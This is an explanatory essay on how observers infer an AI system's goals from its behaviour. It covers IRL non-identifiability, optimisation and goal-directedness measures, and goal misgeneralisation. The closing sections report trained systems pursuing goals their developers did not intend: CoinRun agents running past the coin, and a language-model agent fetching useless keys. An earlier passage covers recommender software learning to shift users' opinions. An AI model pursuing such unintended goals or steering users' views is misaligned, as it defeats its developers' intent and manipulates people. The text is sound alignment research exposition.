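where *β* measures how careful it is. In cell 4, moving right is worth 0.9 more than staying, if cell 5 is worth 1 per step and the other cells nothing. With *β* = 1, the robot moves right about 2.5 times as often as it stays. If cell 5 were worth 2, it would move right about 6 times as often. A perfect robot moves right every time in both cases. The frequency of the slips shows how much the robot would lose by them, though only to an observer who knows *β*. Otherwise, a careless robot that wants something badly looks just like a careful one with a milder desire.

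Two freedoms remain even for this noisy system. One of them, *potential shaping*, adds to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′ the amount

*γ* × *Φ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount (0.9 in the corridor) and *Φ* gives any number the observer likes to each state. Suppose *Φ* is the number of the cell. Then moving from cell 2 to cell 3 earns an extra 0.7, which looks like a taste for walking right. But moving back costs 1.2, and staying in cell 5 costs 0.5 per step for ever. When one adds up these extras over time, with the discount, everything cancels except −*Φ*(starting cell). The robot gets that amount whatever it does, so it has no reason to act differently. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount, so an observer who only wants to predict a perfect chooser can ignore it.

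The other freedom is more serious, and it arises when a reward may depend on where an action leads. The observer can then shift reward between the possible results of an action as long as the average stays the same, and can give any reward to a result that never happens. For example, the robot can't jump straight from cell 1 to cell 5, so one reward function might give −1,000 for that jump and another +1,000, and both would fit everything the robot has done. If someone then builds a passage between the two cells, the first reward function predicts that the robot will avoid it and the second that the robot will rush through.

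Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different effects in the old and new environments, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can give that action any average reward in the new one. The result holds only if rewards can depend on where an action leads. If the robot's reward can depend only on its current cell, as in the first corridor table, arriving in cell 5 through the passage is worth the same as walking there.

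An observer also learns little about places that a system never visits. If people always put the robot down in cell 3, it never enters cells 1 and 2. It might be indifferent to them or strongly averse to them. The observer learns only that they are not attractive enough to draw it away from cell 5.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the machine will do the same job in the same corridor, since every reward that fits recommends equally good policies there. It matters when conditions change. Most sources of evidence about a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest combining observations from several. They also assume in their theorems that the observer has the right model of how the system chooses, but concede that people are rarely perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*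 (2024) analyses the ambiguity and the effects of a wrong model together.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how well the system chooses. They wrote about people, but their argument applies to any system with a policy. They call whatever turns a reward function *R* into a policy a *planner*, *p*. A planner includes all of a system's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy *π* if

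*p*(*R*) = *π*.

They then suppose that the observer already knows the system's whole policy *π*, including what it would do in situations that have never come up, so further experiments would reveal nothing new about its behaviour. Every reward function still fits, because for any reward function *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces *π*.

Here are some of the pairs that fit the robot in the corridor.

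| How it plans | What it is after |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy | Being at the lamp |
| Chooses the worst policy | Being away from the lamp |
| Looks one step ahead and takes the best action | 1 point for whatever it in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Looks one step ahead and takes the worst action | −1 point for whatever it in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores its reward and follows its rule | Nothing |

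Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by running the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
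2. Anyone who has the policy can build the last three pairs in the table with a few extra lines of program.
3. Those three pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also takes very little program, and the signs cancel. So any pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the simplest ones.

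The argument for the first four steps requires a reasonable programming language. In principle, someone could invent a language in which the right answer had a one-letter name, but they would have to know the right answer first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last step a conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one would have nearly solved the problem. They support the conjecture with facts about human error. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures,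 and a person may change their mind when someone argues with them.

Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. This matters to anyone who hopes to serve people's wishes by watching them. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that if a helper has no information about the true reward, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to a helper that knows a person's behaviour perfectly but knows nothing about the person's planner.

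The theorem is much less of a problem for prediction. All the pairs in the table produce the same policy, so they give the same prediction of what the robot will do in every situation the policy covers. Someone who treats goals as tools for prediction, as Dennett does, doesn't need to choose between them once the policy is known. In practice, though, nobody knows the whole policy. An observer who has seen a few dozen journeys has to use them to predict new cases, and "it goes to the lamp" is more useful for this than "it does whatever it does", which gives no help at all.

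For a simple machine, pursuing a goal as well as possible and pursuing the opposite goal as badly as possible may not be rival explanations. Engineers often write a goal as a penalty to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, and "chooses the best policy for being at the lamp" can describe the same program as "chooses the worst policy for being away from the lamp". If a goal is the outcome that a system steers towards when someone disturbs it, only being at the lamp qualifies. People are different because they can want something and consistently fail to act on it. A smoker who wants to give up buys cigarettes every day, and we would be wrong to conclude from this definition alone that he wants to smoke.

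### Wrong goal or wrong belief?

People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. The weakest assumption that is enough to infer a goal depends on the case.

An observer can rule out planners that ignore their reward or choose the worst action by assuming that the system chooses well apart from random slips. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because the observer will read a repeated mistake as a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the bias and the preferences together, which works if the system's actual bias is among those considered.

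Köszegi and Rabin propose a different kind of assumption, about what someone's goals don't depend on. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row. She can now bet on tails, which wins her a dollar with probability 0.45 if the next flip is tails, or on heads, which wins her a dollar with probability 0.55 if it is heads. She bets on tails, which gives her a 22.5 per cent chance of winning, although heads would have given her 27.5 per cent.

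Perhaps she enjoys betting that a run will end. Or perhaps she values money equally after heads and after tails, but wrongly thinks that tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Köszegi and Rabin prefer the second explanation because it explains other choices as well. Suppose that after the same six heads, she would rather get blueberries if tails comes up and huckleberries if heads does than the reverse, and that after six tails her preference switches. If she thinks each run is about to end, she is choosing the bet she thinks more likely to give her blueberries, so she likes them more. If she just enjoys betting on changes, we can't tell from these choices which berry she prefers.

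This is a good reason to attribute a mistake. The observer doesn't have to decide what she ought to want, but does have to assume that her liking for money and fruit has nothing to do with coins. That is hard to doubt for a person, but an observer may have no comparable assumption about an unfamiliar machine. A robot that follows lamps may have a false belief about chargers, but we can't say that it would be absurd for the robot to want lamps, as it would be for a person to want a dollar only after tails.

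An observer can sometimes tell which goal a system has by looking inside it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her aims in the two cases are opposite, but her beliefs about who will win also differ, so she calls in both.

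If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half. The other Alice's program would estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call when it is *below* a half. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the names of a program's variables may mislead, so the reader has to know what the variables stand for. An observer without the program could show Alice Bob's cards before she decides, which would fix her beliefs about who would win. She would then call with the stronger hand if she wanted money and with the weaker hand if she wanted Bob to win.

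We can treat the thermostat the same way. If an engineer replaces the faulty sensor with an accurate one and leaves the dial alone, the room settles at 20°C. This supports describing the thermostat as having aimed at 20°C and misread the room. It is natural to count the sensor's signal as the thermostat's "belief" and the dial setting as its "desire", because the signal varies with the temperature and the setting doesn't. A sceptic could still insist that the thermostat was aiming at 25°C and that the repair changed its goal.

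### Does all behaviour maximise something?

One pair in the table of planners gives the robot a point for doing whatever it actually does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used almost the same construction in 2018 against a popular argument that advanced AI systems must have goals.

That argument begins with consistency, as Samuelson did. A trader who will pay a penny each time to swap tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea can end up with the same tea and three pennies fewer. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions of this kind, the person acts as if maximising *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear to meet these conditions, since otherwise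 they would be wasting something they value. This seems to imply that a powerful AI system must be pursuing some outcome.

Shah replied that every system maximises the expectation of some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system's policy would choose *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A robot whose motors twitch at random perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch at the moment it occurs. The robot scores 1 at every step, and any other policy would score less. Yet nobody would say that it has a goal. So being able to describe a system as maximising expected utility doesn't show that it is pursuing anything.

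This argument is logically correct, and *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) reaches broadly the same conclusion, though it treats the issue as more complex than Shah did. The argument shows that the claim that a system maximises *some* function is empty, but not every claim about a particular goal is. For example, moving the lamp refuted the claim that the robot in the corridor was after the charger, at least if the robot knew where the charger was.

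An obvious response to Shah is to restrict what a utility function may refer to, since his refers to the system's own actions and its whole history. Suppose the robot's reward may depend only on which cell it is in, and the robot paces from one end of the corridor to the other for ever. The only such reward that explains the pacing gives every cell the same value. If the values differed, the robot would do better to stay in a cell with the highest value. The restriction therefore gives real content to the claim that a robot maximises something, because some behaviour no longer fits.

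The restriction rules out some real goals, because some goals are about histories. A security guard paces a corridor so that no part of it goes unwatched for long, and he could not have that goal if only present positions could matter. We can fix this by including in the state how long ago he last visited each cell. But every such addition admits more goals, and a state that records everything that has happened admits Shah's function again.

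An experiment can refute a goal only if an observer has stated that goal in advance. It doesn't refute Shah's function, because anyone can extend the function to cover whatever the system does next, just as Dennett could attribute new desires to his lectern.

Another way to tell the cases apart is to look inside the systems. A chess program may contain a procedure that scores positions and a search for moves that lead to higher scores, whereas the twitching robot contains a random number generator wired to some motors. Shah accepts that a system that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it would probably behave in a goal-directed way, partly because a utility function has to be fairly simple to be written out explicitly.

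Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a weaker version of the argument that Shah attacked. She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and holds that considerations of coherence still push systems towards it. This is easiest to see in training. If developers score a robot by whether it ends up at the lamp, robots that twitch or pace will score badly, and training will tend to remove those habits. This answers Shah only by adding a premise about how people build AI systems, and he had allowed that such premises might be true. If the lamp and the charger stood together throughout training, the robot's behaviour there would also still fit both goals equally well.

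## Which outcomes an optimised system steers toward

Someone who keeps only the robots that end up at a lamp will get robots well suited to ending up there. But a thing can suit an outcome without doing anything to bring it about. The AI researcher Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), gives the example of a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. A designer optimised the cap's shape to keep the water in, but the cap isn't optimising anything, because it is a rigid object that stays where someone put it.

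Filan objects to a popular kind of definition, under which a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. The bottle cap passes this test, since an open bottle eventually loses its water. Filan adds the example of his own liver because one could reply that the cap is too simple to need a goal. A liver is complicated, and if his stopped working he would die and earn nothing. He can think of hardly anything else it could do that would make him much richer. Yet it would be wrong to say that his liver optimises his bank balance.

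The test also misses some systems that steer, as Filan noticed later in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's stories about people who do something of their own accord but would have ended up doing it anyway. Similarly, if a backup thermostat takes over whenever someone removes the main one, removing the main thermostat makes no difference to the room's temperature, even though it controls the heater while it is there.

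### Optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how hard an outcome would be to hit by chance. The observer ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and counts those at least as good as the actual one. Then

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

Suppose a machine lays out ten coins in a row and prefers rows with more heads. Ten heads is the best of the 1,024 possible rows, so a machine that produces it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one produced.

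| Row | If the machine prefers heads | If the machine prefers tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Nine heads | 6.5 bits | Almost 0 bits |
| Five heads | 0.7 bits | 0.7 bits |
| No heads | 0 bits | 10 bits |

The same ten heads score 10 bits or 0, depending on how the outcomes are ranked. An observer therefore needs to know which outcomes the machine prefers before the formula can give a number.

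If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, Yudkowsky asks, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? He proposes inferring the ranking from some of the evidence and checking whether it predicts the rest well enough to save more bits than it takes to state. Specifying a particular row of ten coins takes 10 bits, and predicting that row once saves only 10, so nothing is gained. If a machine lays out the same row a hundred times, specifying the row saves bits overall. But then "it always makes this row" describes the machine as well as "it wants this row". Yudkowsky thinks we need to talk about optimisation when we can't predict a system's steps in detail but can predict where they will lead.

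The observer also needs to know how likely each outcome would have been without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats this default distribution as a separate assumption, alongside the preferences. If the default were to toss ten coins that each land heads 90 per cent of the time, all ten would come up heads about 35 per cent of the time, so ten heads would count as only 1.5 bits of optimisation.

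Even under both assumptions, a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a result of 10 bits, which chance would produce only once in 1,024 tries, is evidence against an optimiser if any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits.

A thing can also be highly optimised without steering toward any outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which counts as optimised because very few arrangements of the same metal and plastic would get anyone to work. But the car doesn't steer toward that arrangement, since it won't put itself back together if someone takes it apart.

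### Returning to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines a system as optimising if it tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and still does so when something disturbs it on the way. An observer who doesn't know the target can find it by starting the system in many different states and watching where it goes.

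| System | Disturbance | Result | Optimising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle | Some water spills | The water stays spilt | No |
| Liver, supposedly raising a bank balance | A thief empties the account | The liver works as before | No |
| Tree | A storm breaks off branches | New branches grow | Yes |
| Ball in a valley | Someone pushes it uphill | It rolls back down | Yes |

This deals with both of Filan's examples. The liver's owner might work overtime to replace the stolen money, so the whole person can be an optimising system for income even though the liver isn't. The tree shows that an optimising system need not contain a separate agent that acts on the rest. Seeds in many kinds of soil grow into the same kind of tree, and no one part directs the others.

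Flint accepts that the ball is an optimising system, since he was defining something broader than an agent. But his definition is too broad for identifying goals, as were the early definitions based on error correction. He notes that some systems are easier to redirect than others. Turning a dial gives a thermostat a new target, while making the ball settle elsewhere requires reshaping the valley. Although this difference is helpful, Kenton and colleagues doubt that it can locate the agent within a system, because interfering with almost any part will change the outcome.

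Flint's definition can also give the wrong target when a system fails to reach its goal. Suppose a thermostat is set to 25°C, but its heater is too weak for a very cold week. When it is −15°C outside, the heater runs all the time and the room settles at 15°C, whether it starts at 25°C or 5°C. The room also returns to 15°C after someone briefly opens a window. By Flint's definition the target is therefore 15°C, although that is only the temperature at which the walls lose heat as fast as the heater supplies it.

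The thermostat's own goal becomes apparent only if the observer also varies the weather. With the figures used earlier, the room settles at 25°C whenever the outside temperature is between −5°C and 25°C. So the target depends on which disturbances the observer includes, and an observer who includes too few may mistake a limit for a goal.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares and goes left or right. It lands in the square it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips into the opposite one 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise.

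If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the mouse goes left, the chance is 0.3. The experimenter can then change how often it slips, where the cheese usually is, or both.

| Mouse lands where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
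| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left when only one of the two things changes, and will go right when both do, provided the experimenter gives it enough trials to learn about the changes. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does equally well under the original conditions, but it succeeds by accident and won't switch when the conditions change.

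This method can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse stops adjusting its choices to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If it keeps adjusting them to land on the right, it values being there as an end.

Kenton and colleagues use the method to find a goal that developers had tried to exclude. Critics worry that recommendation software nudges people towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the software for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks, so that changing anyone's opinions would not increase its reward.

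Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model is obtained. If developers build it from records of past clicks, it will reflect how people's opinions shifted in response to earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would have been different, and so would the software's policy. The software would then be adapting to the way it influences people, which is goal-directed influence by this definition.

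Most reinforcement learning policies are not agents under this definition, because developers stop adjusting them when training ends. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent instead, just as they count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

That test is too strict for having a goal, though it may be right for agency. A homing torpedo with a properly connected rudder follows a ship that changes course, even though it would never learn to cope with a rudder connected backwards.

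### A score for goal-directedness

To use Kenton and colleagues' method, someone must first divide the facts into ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is today, and "mechanisms", such as how often it is on the right. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that one can often describe the same situation either way, and that the method finds an agent under one description but not the other. They also prefer to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Following Dennett, they measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

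The prediction has to allow for incompetence, since a system may pursue a goal badly. For each level of success that a system could have, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single choice, this is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, in which a number *β* determines how reliably the system picks the better action. The score is

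MEG = max over *β* of the average of [log₂ P*β*(action | situation) − log₂(1/*n*)],

where P*β* is the probability that the model gives to what the system actually did, and *n* is the number of available actions. If there are several decisions, the observer adds up the terms in brackets before averaging.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction and a lamp comes on at random to its left or its right. The robot goes to the lamp 75 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on. The best value of *β* is the one that predicts exactly this, and the score is

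0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.81 + 1 = 0.19 bits.

| How often the robot goes to the lamp | MEG for reaching the lamp |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 0% | 1 bit |

A robot that always avoids the lamp scores as highly as one that always reaches it, because avoiding it every time is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

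MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, so a higher score should not be read as a stronger desire. A longer task offers more opportunity to see this evidence. A robot that makes ten such choices and gets 75 per cent of them right scores 1.9 bits, more than a robot that makes one choice and always gets it right.

#### Why goals must leave out the system's own actions

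Suppose a robot always turns left, wherever the lamp is. It reaches the lamp half the time and scores 0 for the goal of reaching it. But if a goal may refer to the robot's own actions, "turn left" predicts every move, and the robot scores 1 bit. By the same reasoning, every system that acts without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing whatever it does. Shah's utility function, which rewards a twitching robot for each twitch, works the same way. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose which variables a goal may refer to and leave out the system's actions. They note that we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

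Leaving actions out of a goal by name isn't always enough. If a goal may refer to which arm of the junction the robot ends up in, a robot that always turns left scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching the left arm, because its position reveals its turn. The observer can learn more by starting the robot from the opposite direction, where turning left leads to the other arm.

#### Which goal scores highest

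MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where a robot starts in one corner and has to reach another while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and at each size they measured a robot that behaved perfectly. Their figures use natural logarithms, so each unit equals about 1.44 bits.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the reward that the robot maximised | Score for the best goal found by a search |
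|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls by about half because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the robot is pursuing that reward. The score for reaching only the nearest goal squares stays high because the robot always goes to them. The goal that best predicts the robot's behaviour here is narrower than the reward function it maximises. To find out whether the robot would go to a different goal square, an observer would have to block the nearest ones.

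MEG also has difficulty separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as highly for the step as for the outcome. A system directed at a result next week must therefore also look directed at any step tomorrow on which its influence over that result depends. This lets an observer detect goal-directedness before the final result, but a high score for an outcome doesn't establish that the system pursues that outcome for its own sake.

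A side effect can score as well as the goal itself. If a floorboard creaks whenever the robot at the junction reaches the lamp, and at no other time, the robot scores 0.19 bits for wanting the creak. The score depends on the conditions in which the observer measures it, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing systems under altered conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. The best way to combine the two approaches seems to be to use MEG to find goals that fit, then nail down the floorboard so it can't creak and see whether the robot still goes to the lamp.

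### Comparing a policy with randomly chosen ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to measure whether a system has some goal without first saying which. They imagine producing policies in two ways. One is to choose a policy at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then pick a policy that is nearly the best for it. The goal-directedness of a policy *π* is the ratio

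*G*(*π*) = P(*π* | random reward function) / P(*π* | random policy).

A small version of this is easy to calculate for the robot in the corridor of five cells. It can stay or move one cell either way, except that it can't leave the corridor at the ends. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 policies without randomness, so the chance of picking any one of them blindly is 1/108. Now suppose someone puts a reward in one cell, chosen at random, and gives the robot the best policy for reaching it. The policy "go to cell 5 and stay there" comes up with probability 1/5. Its ratio is therefore

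(1/5) / (1/108) = 21.6.

A robot that always goes to cell 1 gets the same 21.6, so the ratio doesn't reveal the goal. A robot that paces between two cells gets 0, because pacing is never the best way to reach a single cell. As with MEG, choosing a different set of possible goals would change the result. If rewards could depend on how long ago the robot last visited each cell, some kinds of pacing would score well.

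Nobody can list all the policies of a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which of the two ways a policy came about. If both ways are equally common and the classifier assigns probability *q* to the reward-based one, the ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*). They tried this on 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies chosen for a reward did this less often and tended to reach more states.

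They also adapted the idea to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, by training copies of it on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on a single random token in each text. They hoped that scarce feedback would stand in for a rarely available reward, which forces a system to plan further ahead. A classifier given the copies' internal activity could then rank models trained on a different set of problems in the expected order, from those with feedback on one token, to ten tokens, to every token.

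This is good evidence that the amount of feedback leaves a detectable trace in a model, but poor evidence about goals, because nothing independent shows that the models with scarce feedback were more goal-directed than the others. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems really are goal-directed, and they call their results preliminary. MEG has the advantage that an observer can check its scores, since a goal with a high score should predict what the system does.

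### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any measure depends on the observer's model, including how the model defines the agent, its possible goals and its surroundings.
2. Nothing in the system determines which model is correct.
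3. Several interpretations can each predict the system well for different purposes.
4. So the result describes the fit between a model and a system, and not an underlying property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with problem cases, most of them variations on the mouse and the cheese. In one, there is no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour then looks the same as the best possible behaviour, and they say that whether such a mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer sets up the model.

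These cases are a weak objection to MEG, because it gives both mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there, but this only means that the situation provides no evidence. MacDermott and colleagues had already warned that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that there is none. An experimenter can test for the goal by putting the cheese back.

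The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can draw all such distinctions without impractically precise definitions of the goals. An experimenter can tell apart any two of these goals that lead to different behaviour, for example by offering the mouse a yellow sponge. But the list of possible goals is endless, and a measure covers only those that someone has thought to include.

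Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first mouse to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This limits what researchers can measure in practice, but it doesn't count against objectivity, because a quantity can have a definite value even if it is impossible to calculate.

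Rajcic and Søgaard found that looking inside a system may not help either. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in such networks, because very different weights can do the same job. The experiment shows only that these classifiers couldn't find the task in these weights. They might have done better with the networks' activity, which Xu and Rivera used.

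A result can depend on an observer's choices without being a matter of opinion. The premises of the main argument are largely true, and every measure in this section does depend on such choices. But a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, once an observer has chosen the junction, the two actions and the lamp, anyone who repeats the measurement on the robot will get 0.19 bits.

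The comparison with speed is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed relative to the train into one relative to the track, but no such rule converts a score for one set of variables into a score for another. Two observers who choose different variables may therefore be able to settle which score matters more only by comparing how well each predicts what the system does next. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, which an observer could do without first listing goals.

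### What in a system determines its effects

Filan hoped for a definition of optimisation that someone could apply by reading a program without running it, because running an unknown optimiser might be dangerous. The best-known attempt comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. According to *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, they call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. This excludes the bottle cap, the liver, the ball and the tree. But applying it requires recognising a search and an objective among a system's parts. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the definition he wanted.

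Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, asked in 2023 what determines a powerful mind's ultimate effects on the world. He distinguishes the element that specifies those effects, such as a utility function, from whatever else the mind needs for that element to play that role, and he distinguishes both from the process that builds them.

The element isn't enough by itself. The 20 on the thermostat's dial, for example, is a target only because of the sensor and the heater that work with it. An engineer who found the 20 but knew nothing about the sensor or the heater could not predict the room's temperature.

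Benson-Tilsen thinks that humans have no single element that determines their ultimate effects, at least not yet, and that other minds may start out without one. He also doubts that a goal can always be separated from the machinery that carries it out, or from the process that made them both. For example, someone may want children partly because of what they have learned about evolution, and it is hard to say whether that knowledge belongs to the goal or to its history. Such a mind may have no separate part that an engineer could adjust to set its goal.

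## Trained AI systems whose goals differ from their developers' intent

Developers who train an AI system know what they wanted from it and what they rewarded, but not necessarily what goal it learned, and they seldom find a goal written down inside it. The reward may fail to capture what they want. For example, a faulty sensor can make training favour a room at 25°C when the developers want 20°C. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be right, but the system still learns the wrong goal because pursuing that goal produced just as much reward during training.

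| | Heating controller with a faulty sensor | Program trained on the game CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers wanted | A room at 20°C | The coin |
| What training rewarded | A sensor reading of 20, which means a room at 25°C | The coin |
| What the system learned to pursue | A sensor reading of 20 | The right-hand end of the level |

### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained programs on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The programs earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained programs still went past the obstacles to the end of the level,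 often without collecting the coin.

The reward wasn't at fault, since the program received it only for getting the coin. The program also kept its skill when the coin moved. If it had started running into lava, the researchers would have concluded that it couldn't cope with unfamiliar levels. Instead, it did something difficult very well, though it wasn't what they wanted it to do.

The remedy was to separate the coin from the wall during training. Langosco and colleagues trained several programs, varying how often the coin was placed at random. The more often it was, the less often a program ran past the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that quite a small change could be enough. A program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

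*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes a program that kept learning in the new levels and learned to go for the coin, although it never received any information about reward there. A learner can tell from levels in which the coin and the wall are far apart that there are two possible goals, but not which one the developers intended. The learning method therefore has to contain some assumption that favours the coin.

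In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program, drawn as a mouse, to find a yellow line in a maze, and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It tended to go to the gem, which is evidence that it was following colour rather than shape. As the researchers point out, this is goal misgeneralisation only if the developers wanted the mouse to collect lines. If the developers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success.

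### Useless keys

People can tell a language model what they want, which they could not do with the CoinRun program. They describe a task in a *prompt*, the text that the model responds to. A modern model usually understands the request, but it can still pursue a different goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate to a goal square in mazes drawn with text characters. In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

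Other mazes had two equally short routes, one with a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same mazes without the key, though a difference that small may be due to chance.

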